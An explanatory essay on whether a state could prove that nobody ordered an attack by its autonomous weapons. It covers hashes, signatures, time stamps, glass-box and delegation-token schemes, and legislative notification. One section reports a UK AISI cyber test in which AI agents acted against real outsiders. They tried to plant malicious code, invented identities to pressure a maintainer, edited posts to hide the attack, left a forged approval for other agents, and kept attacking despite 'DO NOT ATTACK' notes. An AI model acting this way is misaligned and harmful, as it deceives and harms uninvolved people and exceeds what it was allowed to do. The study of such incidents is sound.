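# Verifiable authorization records: could a state prove that it did not order an attack by its AI?

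## The problem of proving that an attack was not ordered

An authorization record shows who permitted which system to do what, within which limits and when. Armed forces already keep such records for their own use, as written orders, radio logs and rules of engagement. Military AI has prompted the more ambitious idea of a record that a foreign government could check. An AI system that chooses and carries out actions by itself might attack another country without being told to, and the state that owns the system would then want to show that nobody ordered the attack.

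Suppose that state A keeps a group of armed drones at sea under the control of an AI system. The drones sink a patrol ship of state B and kill part of its crew. B's navy uses wreckage and radio traffic to trace the drones to A. A's government admits that the drones belong to it and says that it regrets the deaths, but that nobody ordered the attack. A is the acting state, and B is the rival, which has to decide whether to believe the denial.

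B has reason to doubt A's denial, because A would say the same thing if it had ordered the sinking. A loses nothing by denying it and gains a great deal if the denial persuades B to hold back a counter-strike. Even an honest government in A's position would therefore struggle to be believed. B's spies are of limited help, because they might find an order that A's commanders gave but could hardly establish that no order existed.

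A case like this combines the questions of who owned the drones, whether anyone in A ordered the sinking, and whether A is responsible for it either way. Wreckage and radio traffic can establish who owned the drones, and in the example they have. An authorization record addresses the second question, which depends on communications between A's people and A's machines that B mostly never saw. Under the law of state responsibility, a state can be responsible for the acts of its organs even when nobody ordered them, so the record mainly affects how B interprets A's intentions and how it responds. If A sank the ship as a matter of policy, B has to expect more sinkings and may want to deter them by force. If the drones acted without orders, B may settle for compensation and the grounding of the drones.

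### A government's test agents act without orders

Policy analysts have rehearsed similar problems, for instance in an exercise on rogue AI agents by the American research organisation RAND. There has also been a real case, though it was small and involved no weapons. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests the most capable AI models, partly to learn how useful they would be to an attacker. One of these tests used agents, which are AI models that work through a long task by themselves with software tools. In August 2026, AISI disclosed that some of these agents had acted against people outside the test.

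The task was a hacking exercise in which an agent had to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, all between 25 and 28 July, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an unrelated public software project and invented several identities to press the project's maintainer into accepting it, but a human maintainer refused. The institute found no resulting harm.

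To measure the models' full capabilities, the institute had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. No agent had broken out of a sealed environment. The institute's general security monitoring raised an alert on 28 July, when data left a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour. Over the following days they reviewed all the runs, partly with automated scanning and partly by reading them.

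They could do this because the institute keeps transcripts of each run, which record the instructions, the agent's actions and the reasoning that the model wrote down. From these it could say which model did what and in what order. The transcripts also support the institute's position that it did not order the attack. AISI states that it never instructed the agent to deceive anyone, and the instructions it has since published are consistent with that. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026), the institute's follow-up study, includes the general instructions used to replicate the incident. They tell the model that it is an expert in a hacking competition, that it must find the flag, and that it should not give up if its first approach fails. They do not mention deceiving anybody or attacking an outside software project.

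There is also no rule against it. Everything that the study's task summary lists as out of scope is part of the test network, such as the agent's own section of it and a server that it must not touch. According to the institute's technical report, quoted by the legal news service Out-Law in *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*, the agents had not been "explicitly told what they were prohibited from doing on the internet". The institute explained that such instructions had not seemed necessary for models with alignment training, which is meant to keep a model within its operators' intentions. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt made matters worse by leading the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the permitted scope.

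Nobody ordered the attacks, but people had set the goal, encouraged persistence, allowed internet access and left the limits unstated. A's drones could be in a similar position. If A's officers told them to keep a strait clear and never mentioned B's patrol ships, A could truthfully say that it gave no order to sink one, but B might not accept that as an adequate answer.

The follow-up study gives some reason to doubt that a clear prohibition would have stopped the agent. Järviniemi and colleagues put Mythos 5 back at the point where it was about to submit the malicious code, with simulated tools and no internet, and edited the working notes that the model relied on. They added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real outsider beyond the authorised targets. The model went on with the attack in every sample. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK",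 it still went on in 3 of 25 samples. A real prohibition would normally be in the operator's instructions, where a model might give it more weight than in its own notes. In 100 separate simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an out-of-scope party in 60% of runs, and five of the seven other models did so at least occasionally. Some models' reasoning treated a routine message to carry on with the task as permission to attack.

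These figures come from hacking exercises and are not direct evidence about drones. They also vary a lot between models. Two of the eight never attempted delivery, though one of these, a recent Anthropic model, often identified the exercise as a possible test of its alignment. The figures still matter to the ship case because B will find A's denial easier to believe if AI systems are known to do such things, as they have been since 2026.

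The institute's records are weaker on what the agent understood. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, from iTnews, quotes a passage of reasoning in which the agent judged it likely that "GitHub is genuinely real", referring to the public site that hosts the software project. The agent nevertheless seems to have concluded that the developers were part of the exercise, and in notes for its own later use it called real people "personas". Järviniemi and colleagues relied heavily on the agent's reasoning and notes, and concede that they have no clear way to verify them, since they come from the model under investigation. This is less damaging to a denial like A's than it may look, because the drones' reasoning about the ship is evidence of why they fired, while the evidence about orders is in the messages that people sent to the drones. A separate machine can record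 those messages without relying on the drones' own account.

GitHub, a company outside the government, confirmed that some of the agents' actions on its site broke its terms of service. But GitHub could not see the agents' instructions, just as B cannot learn A's orders from the wreckage. Anthropic did have access to transcripts. Under an agreement with the institute, a few researchers on each side worked from the full versions and a larger group from redacted ones. The company published its own analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on 23 October. But Anthropic is not a disinterested reader, because it developed the model that caused most of the trouble.

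The institute also wants a review by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models and investigates incidents. In August the two were still settling the review's scope. When the follow-up study came out in October, the institute was sharing transcripts with METR, but no review had appeared. The public's evidence that the instructions contained no order to attack outsiders is therefore the institute's word, the text its researchers printed and the agreement of a company with a stake in the matter.

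Most people will probably find the institute's account sufficient, since it is embarrassing to the institute, nobody died, and a British research body has no obvious reason to attack a hobbyist's software project. But even mild disclosures like this meet with suspicion. Anthropic and OpenAI had reported incidents of their own a few days earlier, and Out-Law notes that some commentators wondered whether those were publicity stunts. A would find it much harder to convince B, because A's denial serves its own interests, B's sailors are dead, and B may think of several reasons why A would want the ship gone.

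### Hashes, signatures and time stamps

In the British case, when someone publicly challenged the malicious code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also left a false message for other AI agents, disguised as an automated notice, saying that its code change had been approved. The message appears in a diagram from the technical report that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes. B would suspect A's officials of altering records and forging approvals in the same way. A more convincing record would need to guard against both, and cryptography has long had standard tools for doing so.

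A hash function takes a file of any length and computes a short string of fixed length, called a hash, that serves as the file's fingerprint. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces a string of 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing even a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. The only known way to recover a file from its hash is to guess the contents and hash each guess, so a very short or predictable file needs some random characters added before it is hashed. In the ship case, A could give B the hash of its order log every evening without revealing any of the orders. If A deleted a line after the sinking, the log would no longer match the hash B held.

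A digital signature is a code that shows that someone used a particular secret key to approve a message. The signer keeps this key secret and publishes a second key linked to it. The signer's computer calculates the signature from the message and the secret key, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message. The check fails if even one word has changed. A signature is only indirect evidence of who signed, because a thief or a deputy with the secret key could also sign. In the ship case, A's fleet commander signs the order "patrol the strait until Friday", and B's inspectors can later check that the order has the commander's signature and that nobody has reworded it.

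A date inside a document is weak evidence when its author controls the clock. A trusted time stamp addresses this by using an outside body's clock. The author sends that body a hash of the document, but not the document itself. The body adds the time, signs the hash and the time together, and returns the result. This stamp proves that the document existed by that time, but the document may be older and its contents may be false. In the ship case, a stamp from midnight before the sinking would show that A had not written its log of the previous day's orders after the sinking to suit its story.

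Several published schemes, including one known as the glass box, apply tools of this kind to military AI. They are meant to prove that a human did order an attack, by producing a signed order that can be checked, whereas A has to convince B that no such order exists. In the simplest version of the proposal, A logs and signs every order it gives to its armed AI systems and regularly lodges time-stamped hashes of the log with an outside party. After the sinking, A opens the log to B, or to an inspector B trusts, who checks that nobody has altered it and that it contains no order to attack the ship.

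## What counts as an order

Before searching A's log for an order, B's inspector has to know what would count as one. If A says that nobody ordered the sinking, it could be denying any of five things: a specific order to attack the ship, a standing authorization that covered the attack, a broad objective that the drones chose to pursue by attacking, knowing toleration of a likely attack, or an unexpressed wish for the attack. A could truthfully deny one of these while another was true, and they leave very different traces.

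### Five things a state might deny

A specific order is a person's instruction to attack an identified target, which can be a group. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) counts a particular flotilla as a "specific target group" but not a general class, such as one model of tank. By that test, "sink the patrol ship at the north end of the strait" and "attack B's third flotilla" are both specific orders. Such an order normally leaves a message with a sender, a time and a target, which an authorization record is meant to capture. But the absence of a specific order means little if the weapon is autonomous, which the directive defines as able, once activated, to select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Nobody needs to name a target for such a weapon, so A could honestly deny giving a specific order even after an attack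 it intended.

A standing authorization is permission given in advance for a class of actions, with no separate order for each one. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a swarm of ten autonomous drones that killed at least two combatants in a field near Bakhmut, Ukraine, about two years earlier. A Ukrainian drone maker said of the selected area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". Nobody had picked out the soldiers who died, but whoever launched the swarm had in effect permitted attacks on anyone in the field. The written trace of a standing authorization is the signed text of the permission, including its limits, which may date from weeks before the attack. An authorization record can capture this text if it includes every permission still in force. An inspector who read only the messages from the day of the sinking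 would miss it.

A broad objective, such as "Keep the strait clear", states a result and leaves open whether the system may attack anything to achieve it. Unlike with a standing authorization, nobody could tell from the text alone, before the event, whether it permitted this kind of attack. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft internet standard, addresses the same difficulty in civilian AI agents. It calls the agent's objective its "Mission", which is typically in ordinary language. A planning step has to turn the Mission into specific permissions, and the draft leaves that step out of its scope. In the ship case, A and B would argue about that step. A log could hold the objective word for word, along with any requests for permission that the drones derived from it, but whether sinking a ship was a fair reading of the objective is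 a matter of judgment.

Knowing toleration means that people with the power to stop or restrict the drones knew that such an attack was likely and left the drones running. The evidence would be in test reports, engineers' warnings and the minutes of meetings at which nobody acted. An order log would normally contain none of this, because letting a machine carry on requires no message. A could extend the record to cover each warning and the officer who acknowledged it, but A and B might still disagree about how likely an attack must be to count. If trials had shown the drones firing on the wrong kind of vessel once in 200 patrols, and A then sent them on 400, its officials would find it hard to claim that the sinking was unexpected, even though none of them chose it. Lawyers also disagree about whether recklessness over an attack's effects is enough to make someone guilty of a war crime, according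 to *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022).

Finally, A's president may have wanted the ship sunk and told nobody. That wish would not appear in any record of communications, though it might appear in a diary. The wish alone also could not have caused the attack, since nothing passed from the president to the drones. B still has reason to care, because a government that welcomes one sinking is more likely to allow another.

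### Tying an approval to its terms

A log can separate permitted attacks from others only if each permission states the exact target, area, time window and weapon, and who approved it. Companies face a milder version of this problem when they let AI agents book flights or open patient files. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) propose authenticated delegation, which would let an outside service verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, which person the agent acts for, and what that person has allowed it to do.

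The scheme uses three digital documents, called tokens. One identifies the person and another the agent. The third, the delegation token, sets out what the agent may do, when the permission expires and where to check whether the person has withdrawn it. The person signs the delegation token, which can also contain hashes of the two identity tokens so that nobody can transfer the permission to a different agent unnoticed. For A's drones, the identity tokens would identify the fleet commander and the drone group, and the delegation token would be the order. An authorization gate, which blocks any action that a valid signed order doesn't cover, could then compare every intended strike with the order's terms.

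Descriptions of tasks are harder to compare in this way than clock times and coordinates. South and colleagues argue that machine-readable rules work best for things people can list and classify, such as files or websites, and that plain-language instructions are too imprecise to serve as the only control. They suggest that a language model translate a person's instructions into formal rules for that person to review. A's commander might write "leave civilian shipping alone" and approve a rule that excludes vessels broadcasting a civilian identification signal. The log should keep both versions, because a fishing boat with a broken transmitter is covered by the commander's words but not by the rule. The check on the target term is also weak because the gate relies on the drone's own sensors to identify the target, so a drone that mistakes a ferry for a warship will pass.

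Kasselman and colleagues distinguish an access token, which an agent can typically use for many transactions, from a transaction token, which is valid for one transaction with fixed details. This is close to the difference between a standing authorization and a specific order. The protocol in *Provable Authority* (2026), which covers human staff as well as AI agents, checks each action against individual and total limits before issuing a single-use credential, so a permission for three strikes could not cover a fourth. If a lead drone passes its permission to the rest of its group, cryptography can prevent the permission from growing, according to the survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), although a model may have chosen the original scope.

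The draft by Kasselman and colleagues also lets agents obtain authorization on their own behalf, so a valid permission need not come from a person, and A's log would have to record which grants a human approved. The log would also need more detail than the draft requires. The draft's minimum audit entry includes the agent, the person or system it acts for, the action requested, the decision and the time. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, found that the fields required by the draft's September successor omit the details that determine an action's effect, such as the recipient of an email. A similar entry for the drones could read "strike requested, approved, 08:50" and leave B unable to tell which target had been approved.

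### A grant for area R

Suppose A's commander signs a grant permitting strikes on radar emitters in area R from 06:00 to 09:00. The drones then carry out three attacks, all inside R.

| Attack | Target fits? | Time fits? | Within the grant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ship with no radar switched on, 08:50 | No | Yes | No |
| A radar on land, 09:10 | Yes | No | No |
| A radar mounted on a ship, 08:50 | Yes | Yes | Yes, as worded |

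The attack on the ship without a working radar is outside the grant because the grant covers only radar emitters. But large ships normally carry navigation radar and use it at sea, so the wording covers most of the larger ships in R, even if the commander meant coastal air defences.

The attack on the land radar came ten minutes after the window closed. If the drone had fired at 08:58 and the missile had taken twelve minutes to arrive, its authorization would depend on whether the window applied to the launch or the impact, so the grant needs to specify which. Under the US directive, it is probably the impact, because systems must complete engagements within a timeframe and area consistent with the commander's and operator's intentions, or else stop or get further input from the operator. The commander might also have signed an extension at 09:05, so an inspector has to check every grant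 in force at the time of the attack.

The radar on the ship meets every term of the grant, so A could not truthfully say that no authorization covered the attack. A could still say, perhaps truthfully, that it never meant to hit ships. The directive uses the term "unintended engagement" for force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, so an attack can be both authorized on paper and unintended. Adding "on land only" to the grant would have excluded this attack. The grant also names no weapon, so it covers both a small warhead that wrecks the antenna and a large one that sinks the ship with its crew.

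### Hidden orders, hints and careless clicks

A's engineers could build the order into the drones. They might train them in simulation and reward them for sinking vessels shaped like B's patrol ships, or describe such vessels as priority targets in the prompt that the drones' AI reads at start-up. On the day of the attack, A's officers would send only "begin patrol", and the message log would contain no order to attack. The engineers' input is still a specific order if someone chose it to make the drones attack that particular ship or flotilla. If it covers every ship of the type, it is a standing authorization. In either case, it does not matter that the engineers gave the instruction months earlier and through an unusual channel. If they had instead rewarded control of the strait and the drones had learned by themselves to sink ships, the input would have been a broad objective.

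The training files might not reveal which of these the engineers intended, but without them an inspector would have nothing to examine. A usable record would therefore have to cover prompts, training objectives and software versions as well as radio messages. *Defining Autonomy*, by the American think tank CSIS, argues that the software that selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. On that view, a change to the software should require the same paperwork as a change to the weapon.

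A message can also set off an attack that its sender never had in mind, as the routine messages to carry on sometimes did in the British institute's tests. The sender of such a message has not ordered an attack, though B might not readily believe that.

A leader's hint is harder to classify. Suppose A's defence minister remarks to an admiral that nobody would miss B's patrol ship. A human subordinate can act on the remark, but the drones don't receive it, so somebody has to turn it into an input, for instance by widening the patrol area or removing an exclusion. The log would contain that change and the admiral's signature, but not the remark. An inspector could ask why the admiral made the change two days before the sinking. If the minister meant the admiral to bring about the attack, the remark was an off-log order, one given through a channel the log does not cover, and A's denial is false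 even though every log entry is genuine. If the admiral responded only by ignoring warnings about the drones, the log might show nothing.

Zhao invents an example of a careless or ambiguous approval. A firm claims that a person approves every external email. Its agent emails an attachment to a press address after someone confirms the action in the agent's chat window, but the separate server that issues permissions has no grant for it. Zhao concludes that the email broke the firm's policy. Kasselman and colleagues also hold that a confirmation on the agent's own screen is not an authorization until the server issues a verifiable grant.

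This strict rule makes sense for a firm that wants to prove that a person approved something. But A wants to prove that nobody approved the attack, and the rule would let it dismiss an officer's click on "confirm" as no authorization. When A denies ordering an attack, any confirmation by a person with authority over the drones should count against A, even if no formal grant followed.

An officer may also sign a valid grant without understanding it. South and colleagues warn of "prompt fatigue", in which people who receive too many requests approve them without proper review. If a signature counts as permission under A's own procedures, the attack was authorized even if the officer did not review the request properly. A could record what the screen displayed and how long the officer took to sign. A two-second approval of a long list of targets would suggest that the officer had not read it,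 but as Zhao points out, neither a confirmation nor a grant shows what the person understood.

### What military policy requires

The 2023 US directive deals mainly with approving weapons and much less with approving attacks. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon system before formal development, and three must approve it again before the armed forces field it. Some systems are exempt, including operator-supervised ones that defend manned bases and ships against incoming weapons, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. A substantial change to the algorithms or the intended targets requires a new review. American engineers who retrained a weapon to seek out one country's patrol ships would therefore create a written record, provided they followed the rules.

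The directive also calls for technology that relevant personnel can audit, but it does not require anyone to record who approved each engagement. It also does not apply to autonomous cyber capabilities, so it would not cover a military version of the agents in the British hacking exercise.

A newer version may have replaced this directive. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it, and in July Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending. The memorandum's public text stresses the chain of command and commanders' accountability but does not call for records of individual approvals. A week after the memorandum appeared, Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the Pentagon, concerned that a hurried revision could shorten testing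 or limit commanders' judgment over the use of force.

International rules are more general. A United Nations expert group agreed in 2019 that states must ensure accountability for autonomous weapons, including by operating them within "a responsible chain of human command and control". Bo and colleagues found it unclear what such a chain looks like for these weapons, but thought digital logs might help investigators trace conduct back to people. The UN group adopted the report of its 2024–2026 sessions on 4 September 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). In mid-November, Castellanos-Jankiewicz wrote that governments were about to decide whether to negotiate a treaty. For now, a state that wants a record detailed enough to support a denial will probably have to create one on its own initiative.

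### Denials that a log could address

A would do better to replace "nobody ordered it" with claims that an inspector can check. Zhao's requirements for a claim about an AI agent also suit this case. Before anyone opens the records, the claim should specify the policy, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it, who writes those records, and the rule for deciding whether it is true. A might claim that at 08:50 on the day of the sinking, no order or grant in force, from anyone able to command the drones, permitted an attack on a vessel at that position. A single signed grant permitting such an attack could refute this. Confirming it is harder, because A would have to show that the log is complete, which requires a record that A does not write.

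A claim in this form denies that A gave a specific order or a standing authorization, and an order log could directly address only these two denials. If A gave the drones a broad objective, it can disclose the wording and let B judge how naturally a sinking follows from it. A denial of knowing toleration depends on whether A recorded its engineers' warnings before it had any reason to hide them. No log can show what A's leaders privately wanted, so B will have to judge that from their conduct, starting with whether they ground the remaining drones.

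## Proposed schemes for recording who authorized an attack

The most detailed published design for such a record came out of a campaign to ban autonomous weapons. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics that supports a ban, needed to explain how to check that states were obeying one. Gubrud and Altmann (2013) addressed this in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*. The treaty they envisioned would outlaw drones that choose their own targets but allow remotely controlled ones, although the same machine can be either, depending on its software. They thought it virtually impossible to verify that a drone had no autonomous mode, and expected armed forces to reject software inspections as far too intrusive.

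Their solution was to check attacks instead of weapons. For each attack, the state would keep a record showing that a person had selected the target and given the order to fire. Gubrud (2014) later argued in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* that a requirement for human control of every attack may be verifiable even if a ban on the machines is not. The scheme was built to prove that a human ordered an attack, whereas A needs to prove that it did not order one.

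### The glass box

Suppose A has joined the treaty and one of its officers sinks B's patrol ship with a remotely controlled drone. The officer's console records the video and other data on the screen, along with the commands it receives. A camera films the officer's hands on the controls. The record also contains codes identifying the officer and the commander accountable for the attack. These codes might be stored on physical keys. The weapon would not work without the keys, and the officer and commander would have to keep them under their control at all times.

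When the officer gives the order to fire, the system saves the data from just before the target was selected up to the order, and A keeps this recording. A device attached to the console stores the recording's hash and the time of the order, which Gubrud and Altmann together call a "use of force identifier". They call the device a "glass box" because its hardware and software are known and open, unlike those of a black box.

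The console's glass box then sends the identifier to a second glass box on the drone. The second box detects the missile launch, with its own sensors or through a signal from the weapon, and stores the time and a hash of the drone's own data. The order could have caused the launch only if the console's recorded time is earlier than the drone's. For example, an order at 08:50:03 could have caused a launch at 08:50:05, provided that the two clocks agree to within two seconds. The identifier on the drone also shows that this drone was in contact with this console at about the time of the attack.

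An international body set up by the treaty keeps a register of all remotely operated weapons. Its inspectors visit A from time to time, download the identifiers, and check that the glass boxes work and that A has installed them properly. The body never holds the recordings. According to Gubrud and Altmann, a thief who broke into its database would find only "strings of gibberish". That is true of the hashes, but the time stamps would still show when and how often A had attacked.

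If someone later suspects that the drone fired by itself, the body asks A for the recording, hashes it and compares the result with the identifier it already holds. A match shows that nobody has altered the recording since the attack. A could then reveal selected details to an inquiry and keep the rest secret.

Gubrud and Altmann describe their proposal as a conceptual sketch. They concede that proving a particular person gave a command is difficult, and claim only to make the evidence hard to forge. A video of hands does not show whose they are, and anyone who holds a key can use it. According to the survey *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), more cryptography would also not show that the person understood and intended the specific effect.

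The treaty still works despite this weakness because it makes someone accountable for every attack, even if that person misunderstood what the drone was about to do. The weakness is a bigger problem for A, because if the console holds an order signed with the commander's key, B will treat it as the commander's order, and A will have trouble showing that somebody else used the key.

### Altmann's later version

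Altmann, a retired physicist and peace researcher at TU Dortmund University in Germany, returned to the scheme eleven years later in *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024). In this version, black boxes at the control station and on the weapon hold the full data under national control, and the glass boxes hold only hashes and times. The recording now runs until shortly after the order to fire. The treaty body can collect the hashes during inspections or remotely through a secure channel.

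A drone that blows itself up on its target would destroy its glass box, so Altmann proposes that it send its data to the control station just before the attack. The station would then compute and store both hashes. This preserves the evidence but makes it less valuable, because both halves of the record would come from equipment on A's premises. Altmann says that rules for such weapons still need to be worked out.

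The treaty body could choose attacks to examine at random or after a complaint. It would have reason for suspicion if, for example, drones reacted faster than a human operator could, or a swarm split into more independent groups than A could plausibly have had operators for. The body would ask for the original data only once the data no longer mattered to the fighting, which might take months but probably not much more than a year. B would have to decide how to respond to the sinking long before then.

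Altmann expects the scheme to be cheap, since armed forces already routinely record their remotely controlled attacks and the necessary software is widely used. But the glass boxes still need to be developed and tested, and the possibility of cheating needs systematic study. Altmann expects states to give the treaty body the original data, because that would show that they had complied, but does not know whether they would ever show the recordings to other countries or their own citizens.

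Altmann's claim that the hash ensures the data handed over is "correct and complete" holds for a single recording, because cutting ten seconds from the video would change its hash. But the hash of one recording does not show whether A recorded every attack, let alone every order.

States could also start before any treaty exists. Altmann suggests that a trusted intermediary could hold the hashes and confirm, when asked, that a recording is authentic. For A and B, the intermediary might be a neutral government that both already deal with. A would routinely send it hashes, and after an incident B could ask whether a recording A produced matched one of them.

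This is probably the most practical part of the scheme for A, since it needs no treaty and reveals very little. But as Altmann describes it, the intermediary would only compare hashes, whereas the treaty body would register A's weapons and inspect its glass boxes. If A had left one control station out of the arrangement, the intermediary could not detect this. A and B would have to agree on inspections separately.

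### The scheme applied to a denial

In the original example, A's drones are autonomous and A says that nobody ordered the sinking. If the drones had carried glass boxes anyway, the boxes could have contained several combinations of entries, and the treaty body and B would have read them differently.

| Entries in the two glass boxes | Meaning for the treaty body | Meaning for A's denial |
|---|---|---|
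| Order at 08:50:03, launch at 08:50:05, identifier on the drone | A human ordered the attack, if the recording confirms it | The denial is false |
| Launch at 08:50:05, no order | The drone probably fired by itself, in breach of the treaty | No order came from this console |
| Launch at 08:50:05, order at 08:50:09 | The order came too late to cause the launch | An operator wanted the attack but did not cause it with this order |

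A record of a launch with no order is the best result A could hope for, but under the treaty it would be evidence of a crime. Gubrud and Altmann want the records to help states falsely accused of letting a machine attack without human control, and such a state clears itself by producing the order. A could use the same equipment to deny giving an order only by admitting that it had fielded a prohibited weapon. The exception is a small class of defensive systems, such as guns that shoot down incoming missiles, which the treaty would allow to fire automatically under human supervision. Altmann thinks it should be investigated whether the scheme can include them.

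Even if no treaty applied, the lack of a recorded order would not prove that A had not ordered the attack. An operator could have used a console without a glass box, or A's engineers could have programmed the drones' targets before they left port, so that no order was needed during the patrol. The scheme covers a person who picks a target and fires from a console, but autonomous weapons are useful largely because nobody has to do that.

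A record of advance instructions would suit such weapons better. *Meaningful human command* (2023) proposes "advance control directives", in which commanders set permissions and limits before an autonomous weapon goes into action. The paper draws on an Australian system of control in which the decision to use a weapon includes targeting permissions, operating parameters and rules of engagement. If A had lodged the hash of such a directive with an intermediary before the patrol, it could later prove what the directive had said. B would learn which attacks that directive permitted, but not whether A had issued another. The proposal is also meant to make commanders responsible for what their weapons do, so it too is designed to connect an attack to a person.

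### Telling a legislature within 72 hours

A different approach is to tell people outside the armed forces what the government has authorized. Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026) propose this for autonomous cyber weapons in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*. These weapons can start cyber operations without a human approving each one. The researchers first distinguish three kinds of attribution and say that a finding on one does not settle the others.

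Technical attribution uses forensic evidence, such as reused code, to establish whose system carried out the attack. Operational attribution requires a documented authorization that identifies the unit or commander who configured and activated the system. Command attribution requires that the commander who authorized the deployment knew, or should have known, what kinds of things the system would do, and did not take reasonable steps to keep its use lawful.

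B has already established technical attribution from the wreckage and radio traffic. Operational attribution would probably go against A too, because it concerns who deployed the drones, not who told them to sink a ship, and an officer certainly sent them on patrol. A and B would therefore be disputing command attribution, which includes knowingly tolerating an attack, something an order log normally doesn't record.

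The law on that point is unsettled. Malik and colleagues cite the appeals chamber of the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which held in *Blaškić* that knowing of "any kind of risk, however low" was not enough to make a commander liable. The statute of the International Criminal Court sets a broader test for military commanders, which includes what they should have known. An engineer's warning that the drones might fire on the wrong ship could matter under either test, but would matter more under the second.

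Outsiders can rarely establish who authorized a cyberattack, even when evidence points to a particular state. Strong evidence links the United States and Israel to Stuxnet, a worm that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges and became public in 2010, but no document showing who authorized its deployment has surfaced. Russian military intelligence released the destructive program NotPetya in 2017, and the decision to let it spread beyond Ukraine remains undocumented.

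Malik and colleagues add democratic accountability to these three kinds of attribution. Within 72 hours of authorizing a deployment for an offensive operation that might affect civilian infrastructure, the government would have to notify a legislative committee with access to classified information. The government would confirm in the notice that it had established internally who deployed and commanded the system, and that someone had assessed whether the likely harm was proportionate. It would also state the scope of the targets and the foreseeable side effects. The committee would not automatically receive the underlying evidence.

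Malik and colleagues then checked whether existing committees could legally receive such a notice. Five of the six they studied have statutory access to secret material and can meet in closed session, but the same laws often bar them from examining particular operations. Australia's committee may not review particular operations that are past, under way or proposed. In Britain, the committee can consider a matter only if both it and the prime minister are satisfied that the matter is not part of an ongoing operation. French law withholds information about ongoing operations and about the instructions the authorities have given for them, which are what an authorization record contains.

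Germany's committee oversees the intelligence services but not the armed forces' cyber units, and India's defence committee has no statutory right to secret briefings. That leaves the intelligence committees of the US Congress, so at most one of the six could receive the notice today, and only for operations run under intelligence law. Military cyber operations come under a separate rule, which requires quarterly briefings to the defence committees. The count rests on the researchers' own reading of the statutes. Three separate runs of a language model on the same laws also gave one committee out of six, but the researchers do not regard this as a substitute for a second human reader.

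They suggest adapting a Canadian rule under which a minister can keep an ongoing operation from a parliamentary committee but must give reasons and end the restriction when the operation ends. A government would send the notice at once, though the committee might have to wait before examining it. If A's navy had told a committee two weeks before the sinking that the drones would patrol the strait and would not fire on ships, A could point to a statement made before it had anything to explain. But a notice sent three days after the authorization might be too late if the drones sank the ship on the second day.

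A dishonest government could write a false notice, so Malik and colleagues want committees to have the power to question the technical staff who carried out the internal review. They argue that keeping false testimony consistent over several rounds of questions is harder than producing a false document. A committee could ask which factors the reviewer weighed when assessing proportionality and at what level the review was approved. An official who had never examined the authorization would struggle to keep inventing answers.

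This is plausible, but the researchers call it a "design inference" and know of no direct test of it in committees that handle secrets. Political scientists have also found reasons to expect legislators to neglect this kind of laborious oversight. As first described, the duty begins only when the government has decided internally that it knows who commands the system, so a government could avoid the duty by never deciding. The researchers propose fixing this by tying the duty to the authorization itself.

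The argument about testimony is weaker still when the question is whether somebody gave an order. An official who falsely claims to have reviewed an operation has to invent a meeting, documents and a chain of reasoning, while an officer who falsely denies sending an order has much less to invent. Questioning could still expose a lie if several officers had been involved and their accounts differed, but the committee would first need to know whom to question. The sessions would also be closed, so B would hear none of the testimony and might suspect A's legislators of protecting their own navy.

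### A treaty clause that would excuse some attacks

*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper by several of the same researchers, comes closer to A's problem. It proposes treaty language that would make a state responsible for harm done by an autonomous cyber system it deployed, even if no human chose the target. The state would escape responsibility if it could show that the harm came from an action outside the system's programmed limits and that the system was under enough human control when the state deployed it.

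The test of human control is a score between 0 and 1. It is a weighted average of how well the state understands the system (25%), how well it can predict the system's actions (25%), whether it can stop the system (30%), how much time it has to do so (10%), and whether it can audit the system's actions afterwards (10%). The score has to exceed a threshold:

threshold = 0.7 × π + 0.3 × (1 − 1/R)

Here π is the probability that the most civilian-looking of the possible targets is civilian, and R is the lowest acceptable ratio of military advantage to harm, which Nayak and colleagues set at 15. The threshold is 0.875 if π is 0.85, and rises to 0.98 if the system might attack something that is certainly civilian. The ferries in the strait would therefore make the excuse much harder for A to obtain, even though its drones sank a naval vessel.

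Hardly any system would qualify. Nayak and colleagues scored eleven cyber operations that governments or security firms have attributed to states, and the highest score was 0.66. They gave a hypothetical well-governed defensive system 0.91, but a language model scored it between 0.80 and 0.82 in three runs. They acknowledge that the weights and scores are illustrative.

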